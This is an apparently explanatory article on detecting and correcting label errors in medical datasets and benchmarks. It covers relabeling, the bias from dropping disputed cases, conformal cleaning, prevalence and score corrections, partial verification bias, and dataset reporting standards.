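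LLMs can also replace doubtful labels during reinforcement learning. Yang, Zhu and colleagues replaced a label with the model's most frequent answer whenever that answer had stayed the same over time and was becoming more common. This raised math test scores by 3.6 to 3.9 points on average. They did not test the method on medical data, where it might replace correct labels with wrong answers if the model consistently used an outdated formula.

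None of these methods can detect an error that looks the same in every source and every similar patient. Yang, Triendl and colleagues mention two other methods for health records, both of which start from a small set of patients whose labels are known to be correct. Such a set can reveal errors in a formula or in the records of a group of patients if it includes the affected patients and its labels come from better evidence than the records that caused the model's mistakes.

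## Correcting the data, the estimates and the report

A team that finds suspect labels can repair them one at a time, or leave most of them as they are and correct the statistics that depend on them. The team needs repaired labels to train a model or study individual cases. If it only wants to know how common a condition is or how well a model performs, an expert check of a sample is usually enough.

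### Four ways to repair a label

The right repair depends on what the record shows.

| What the record shows | Repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One clear answer that differs from the label | Correct the label | The label gives the patient a stroke that the father had |
| Too little information | Mark the item unanswerable | The formula needs albumin, and the note doesn't give it |
| Several defensible answers | Accept all of them | The triage nurse and the ward recorded different arrival times |
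| A question that doesn't suit the patient | Remove the item | The question asks for a correction for high blood sugar, and the patient's is low |

*BenchX* (2026), a benchmark for detecting cancer in scans, applies the first two repairs. Two LLMs were used to extract each patient's age, sex and race, as well as one technical detail of the scan, from radiology reports. Their answers matched for 98% of the scans. Human reviewers checked the rest, correcting the value if the report was clear and entering "Unknown" if it wasn't. They also checked about 1,000 randomly chosen scans, which could reveal mistakes that both LLMs had made.

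Before marking an item unanswerable, a team should search the rest of the chart. *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* describes chart reviews in which reviewers corrected wrong values of a blood sugar test and looked for other information when the test was missing. If some items remain unanswerable, the team must state in the instructions that the model may decline to answer. Each extra answer accepted for an item makes a lucky guess more likely, so the team should require evidence for every answer and not add one just because a popular model gave it.

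It helps to record why each label was in doubt. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the plan for a study of AI that reads prostate scans, sorts mismatches between a program and human annotators into ambiguous sources, annotator errors and extraction errors. Only extraction errors count against the program. The plan treats ambiguity as a limit on accuracy, because even a perfect program can't be expected to score much above 92% on a field if the notes are ambiguous about it for 8% of patients.

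### Why removing disputed cases makes a test easier

Removing every disputed case is quick and leaves only labels that everyone accepts, but it also removes many hard cases, because reviewers tend to disagree about patients with vague notes or several illnesses. Doctors still have to treat those patients. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 cases are disputed and that experts could eventually settle all of them. Removing them would leave 800 cases, probably with a smaller share of hard cases than doctors see in practice.

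| | 800 clear cases | 200 disputed cases | All 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's accuracy | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| Model B's accuracy | 93% | 80% | 90.4% |

Leaving out the disputed cases raises model A's score from 88% to 95%, so it appears to be the better model when it is the worse one. The Dublin study of gestational diabetes also dropped its disputed records, which may have made its test easier.

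Using a model's answers to filter test questions can hide that model's mistakes. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) tested LLMs on reports about stroke treatment. Some reports lacked a fact that the reference labels contained, so an LLM could not fairly be expected to find it. The study therefore scored only the facts for which its strongest LLM had given a valid answer. This removes many impossible questions, but it also removes any question where the strongest LLM overlooked a fact that was in the report. The strongest LLM then loses no points for the omission, and a weaker LLM that found the fact gets no credit. Having people check a random sample of the excluded questions would show how often this happened.

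A team that can't settle its disputed cases can still publish them as a separate set. Readers can then see how many there are and how models behave on them.

### Automatic cleaning and rare patients

Software can also change or delete suspect labels without asking anyone. In *Reliability-enhanced data cleaning in biomedical machine learning using inductive conformal prediction* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the program starts from a small set of cases with trusted labels. It trains a model on the larger, unreliable set and measures how badly each case fits each possible label. Then it compares the result with the trusted cases:

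P-value = (number of trusted cases that fit their own label at least as badly + 1) ÷ (number of trusted cases + 1)

Suppose there are 99 trusted cases, and a patient has the label "no stroke". If only four trusted cases fit their own labels at least as badly as the patient fits "no stroke", the P-value for that label is (4 + 1) ÷ (99 + 1), or 0.05. If 89 trusted cases fit their own labels at least as badly as the patient fits "stroke", the P-value for "stroke" is 0.90. The program switches to the label with the highest P-value if that value exceeds the current label's by a set margin, which was 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 in the study. If every label has a P-value below 0.1, the program deletes the case.

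Zhan and colleagues tested this on three tasks after shuffling up to 80% of the labels outside the trusted set. Shuffling leaves many labels right by chance, so when half of the cases are positive, shuffling 80% makes only about 40% wrong. Cleaning raised a simple model's accuracy in recognizing articles about drug-induced liver damage from 81.2% to 90.5% at the highest noise level. It also raised the AUROC from 0.597 to 0.739 for predicting which COVID-19 patients would need intensive care.

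The program helped much less when there was little to clean. It brought no significant gain on the articles or on a task about types of breast cancer when the researchers had left the labels alone. When they had shuffled more than half of the article labels and used one of the two smaller margins, cleaning sometimes left the data with more wrong labels than before.

The program is particularly likely to relabel or delete rare cases that were recorded correctly. Suppose a healthy 25-year-old has a stroke caused by a torn artery in the neck, and all the stroke patients in the trusted set are over 60. The model will give "no stroke" a high probability, and the program may replace the correct label. If the model instead gives the two labels similar probabilities, both may fit badly, and the program deletes the patient's record. A model trained on the cleaned data then has even fewer examples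 of strokes in young people.

The study didn't measure how many such patients the program lost. Only 60 of its 2,113 COVID-19 patients had needed intensive care, so the trusted set, about an eighth of the data, would have contained about seven of them. The program deleted nobody in this task, which fits its rule. With two possible labels, it can delete a case only if the model correctly classifies roughly 90% or more of the trusted cases.

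Using such a program to choose cases for human review is safer than letting it change labels. A team that does let it change training labels should keep the originals and count the changes by age, sex and diagnosis. A person should decide any change to test labels, because a model that removes the cases it scores as unusual will make the test easier for similar models.

### Correcting a prevalence

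Sometimes the team only needs a total. Suppose that 3.76% of the patients in a dataset have the label "earlier stroke", and that the labels have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. The correction that recovers a patient's true probability from a learned one also works for a whole dataset. In that use it is called the Rogan-Gladen formula, after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

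true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

true share = (0.0376 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0176 ÷ 0.88 = 0.02

The true prevalence is 2%, and the team doesn't need to know which labels are wrong to work this out.

However, when a condition is rare, the result depends heavily on the specificity. If the true specificity is 97%, the corrected prevalence is 0.9%; if it is 99%, the corrected prevalence is 3.1%. Below about 96.2%, the formula gives a negative prevalence. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that an impossible result means the assumed error rates don't fit the data.

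Their example shows how imprecise a correction based on a small validation study can be. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Using error rates from another study, the formula lowers this to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the other study having only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had a false positive result. With no false positives, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been below zero.

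*Disease misclassification in electronic healthcare database studies* also warns that measuring specificity takes very large studies when a disease is rare. It offers formulas for other combinations of known quantities. One of them avoids specificity:

true share = observed share × PPV ÷ sensitivity

In the stroke example, 180 of every 376 positive labels are correct, so the PPV is 47.9%. The corrected prevalence is again 2% (3.76% × 0.479 ÷ 0.90). Reviewers can measure PPV by checking only positive labels, but they still have to look for missed cases to measure sensitivity.

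Both formulas also need error rates that hold for the dataset being corrected. If the rates differ between groups, as in the example of patients who need an interpreter, the team should correct each group separately. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about posts on online platforms, where error rates from a conveniently chosen sample will give a wrong correction if the labeler makes more mistakes on some kinds of post. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction also becomes unstable when labels are so poor that sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. If both are 60%, the formula divides by 0.2, which makes any error in the observed share five times as large.

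### Correcting a model's score

A model's score can be corrected without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Suppose a model scores 68% on 1,000 cases with noisy labels. Experts then label a random 100 of these cases. On this sample, the model scores 70% by the noisy labels and 88% by the experts' labels. The noisy labels therefore understate its accuracy by 18 points in the sample, and the team adds this difference to the score on all 1,000:

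corrected score = 68% + (88% − 70%) = 86%

The result is lower than 88% because, judging by the noisy labels, the sample was slightly easier than the whole test. Statisticians call this method a difference estimator, and recent AI research calls it prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the estimator is right on average however poor the noisy labels are, provided that the cases the experts see are chosen at random. The paper also proves that with enough data the estimator is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen formula.

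The corrected score isn't always more precise than a score based on the experts' labels alone. Suppose the experts overturned 22 of the 100 grades, accepting 20 answers that were wrong according to the noisy labels and rejecting two that were right. The corrected score of 86% would then have a margin of error of about 8 points. If the team ignored the noisy labels and reported the 88% from the experts' labels, the margin would be about 6 points. The noisy labels are so unreliable here that using them in full adds more uncertainty than it removes. If the experts had overturned only four grades, the corrected score's margin would be under 4 points.

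A refined version called PPI++ gives the noisy labels less weight when they are less informative. In the example, the best weight is about 0.3:

corrected score = 88% + 0.3 × (68% − 70%) = 87.4%

The margin is now about 5.5 points, slightly better than with the experts' labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that the result still depends heavily on the number of expert labels, even with unlimited noisy ones.

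The correction can go badly wrong if the sample isn't random. Suppose that among 1,000 answers, the noisy labels mark 200 right answers as wrong and 20 wrong answers as right. In total, 320 answers are marked wrong, and the team asks experts to check 100 of only those. The model's score on this sample is 0% by the noisy labels and about 62.5% by the experts' judgment, so the formula gives 68% + 62.5%, or 130.5%. The team could adjust for rejected answers making up only 32% of the test, which gives 68% + 0.32 × 62.5% = 88%. That is still 2 points too high, because the experts didn't check the answers marked right, 20 of which were wrong.

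The sampled cases must also not have been used to develop whatever produced the noisy labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to train a prediction model and to correct its errors makes the errors look too small.

### Why checking only flagged patients inflates sensitivity

The same problem affects studies of how well a program finds patients with a disease. Reviewers often check every patient the program flags, because there are few, but hardly any of the rest. If they check none of the rest, they find no missed patients, and the sensitivity appears to be 100%. Checking a few helps only slightly if they then treat the reviewed charts as the whole dataset. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) measures the resulting bias and shows how to avoid it.

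One of their examples is a program that uses diagnosis codes, treatments and other coded data to detect whether breast cancer has come back. The team had reviewed the charts of all 3,336 patients at Duke University's hospitals and clinics, so it could compare the results of any quicker method with those of the full review. For 2,503 patients, the charts showed whether the cancer had returned within three years. The published percentages imply that the program flagged 136 of these patients, 68 of them correctly, and missed 40 recurrences among the other 2,367.

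Suppose reviewers had checked all 136 flagged patients and a random 125 of the 2,367 unflagged patients. Among the 125, they would have found about two patients whose recurrence had been missed. Each of the 125 represents 2,367 ÷ 125, or about 19, unflagged patients, so those two represent about 38. Since 68 of the flagged patients had a recurrence, the estimated sensitivity is 68 ÷ (68 + 38), or 64%. Without this weighting, it would be 68 ÷ (68 + 2), or 97%.

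| | Reviewed charts without weights | Reviewed charts with weights | All 2,503 charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 97% | 64% | 63% |
| Specificity | 64% | 97% | 97% |
| Accuracy | 73% | 96% | 96% |

Specificity has the opposite bias, because the reviewed charts include every false alarm but only a few of the patients the program correctly left out. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of 162 situations. On average, the analysis without weights overstated sensitivity by 12.9 percentage points and understated specificity by 38.1. With the weights, sensitivity was about half a point too high, and the other measures had almost no bias.

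Weighting removes the bias but not the uncertainty. If the 125 charts had contained one missed patient instead of two, the estimated sensitivity would have been 78%, and with three it would have been 54%. Tang and colleagues also tried drawing some of the charts from patients with a higher predicted risk, but this didn't consistently improve the estimates for the Duke patients. A simple random sample is therefore a reasonable default.

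The method assumes that chart review always gives the right answer, so no weight can correct for a recurrence that the chart doesn't mention.

### The VALID framework

Researchers who buy or reuse a large extracted dataset need to judge it as a whole. *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes three kinds of test for cancer data extracted by LLMs, together called VALID (Validation of Accuracy for LLM/ML-Extracted Information and Data). The first compares each field with the work of expert abstractors. The second searches for implausible values and contradictions, such as a treatment that ends before it starts. The third repeats an analysis whose result is already known, such as how long patients on a certain treatment live. The paper also recommends reporting accuracy separately for different groups of patients.

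*Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer ... Dataset* (Ward, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applied all three to the records of 373,524 American patients. Two abstractors each read the charts of 349 to 500 patients per test. The LLMs' F1 was about 2% lower than the abstractors' for the diagnosis and its date, and 0.5% lower for whether the cancer still responded to hormone treatment. In a consistency check, 3.3% more patients seemed to have had several rounds of treatment at one stage of the disease in the LLM data than in a human-abstracted dataset. In the replication, median survival for patients on one group of drugs was 25.3 months in the LLM data and 24.4 months in the abstracted data.

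Each test can miss errors that matter. Comparison with abstractors' work can't reveal a false statement in the chart, and a good average can hide poor results for a particular drug or group. *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* (Cohen, 2025) adds that dates only a few days off can put events in the wrong order, even though each field looks accurate. Consistency checks can catch some of these cases, but not a wrong value that is consistent with the rest of the record.

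Replicating a known result tests many fields together, but errors can cancel out. If a program records both the start of treatment and the death a month late, the survival time is still correct. A match on one question is also weak evidence that the data will answer another correctly, and a new question has no known result to match. The comparison is stronger when the known result comes from an outside source, such as a national cancer registry, because a dataset abstracted from the same charts may contain the same errors.

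Researchers at Flatiron Health, which sells such data, developed VALID, and Ward and colleagues all work there too. In a press release about the framework's publication in a peer-reviewed journal, the company tells customers that they can have confidence in decisions based on its data (Flatiron Health, 2026). This doesn't make the tests less useful, but a seller can choose which fields to test and which known results to repeat. Buyers should name the fields and patient groups that matter to them, and repeat at least one analysis themselves.

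### What a dataset report should state

A dataset's users can't allow for errors that its makers don't describe. The table lists what they need to know.

| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Sources | Hospitals, dates, tables and types of note, with the rules for choosing patients and the programs and prompts for extracting facts |
| Versions | A number and date for each release, and a list of changed labels with the old value, the new value and the reason |
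| Error rates | Results for every field and important patient group, with margins of error and the source that served as the reference standard |
| Sampling | How the team chose the cases for review, how many it checked in each group, and each case's chance of selection |
| Reviewers | Their number, training and ties to the project, the counts of agreements and disagreements, and who settled disputes |
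| Blinding | Whether reviewers saw the proposed label, a model's answer or each other's decisions |
| Unresolved items | How many there are, why the team couldn't settle them, and how scoring treats them |
| Corrections | Where to report an error, what evidence to include, and who decides |

The entry for error rates should have one row per field. *CONTEXT-PCa* provides a template that gives the number of cases, how often a model repeats its own answer, how often two models agree, the F1 against the annotators' consensus, and the causes of the mismatches. The two agreement figures measure stability, not correctness.

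Old versions of a test should stay available under their own version numbers, and anyone who publishes a score should name the version used. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a different score reflects a change in the model or in the test, as with some MedCalc-Bench scores. When only the labels change, the test's makers can grade the same saved answers against both versions and publish both scores.

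Users will find errors that the makers missed, but their reports won't be a random sample. Developers have a reason to check a label when their model loses a point, but not when it gains one by repeating the label's mistake. Correcting only the reported errors will therefore tend to raise the scores of models whose developers report the most errors. The makers can limit this by having reviewers judge each report without knowing which model it would help, and by checking a new random sample before each release. Error reports should identify a case by its number and the line in question, because users may not be allowed to post the confidential notes.
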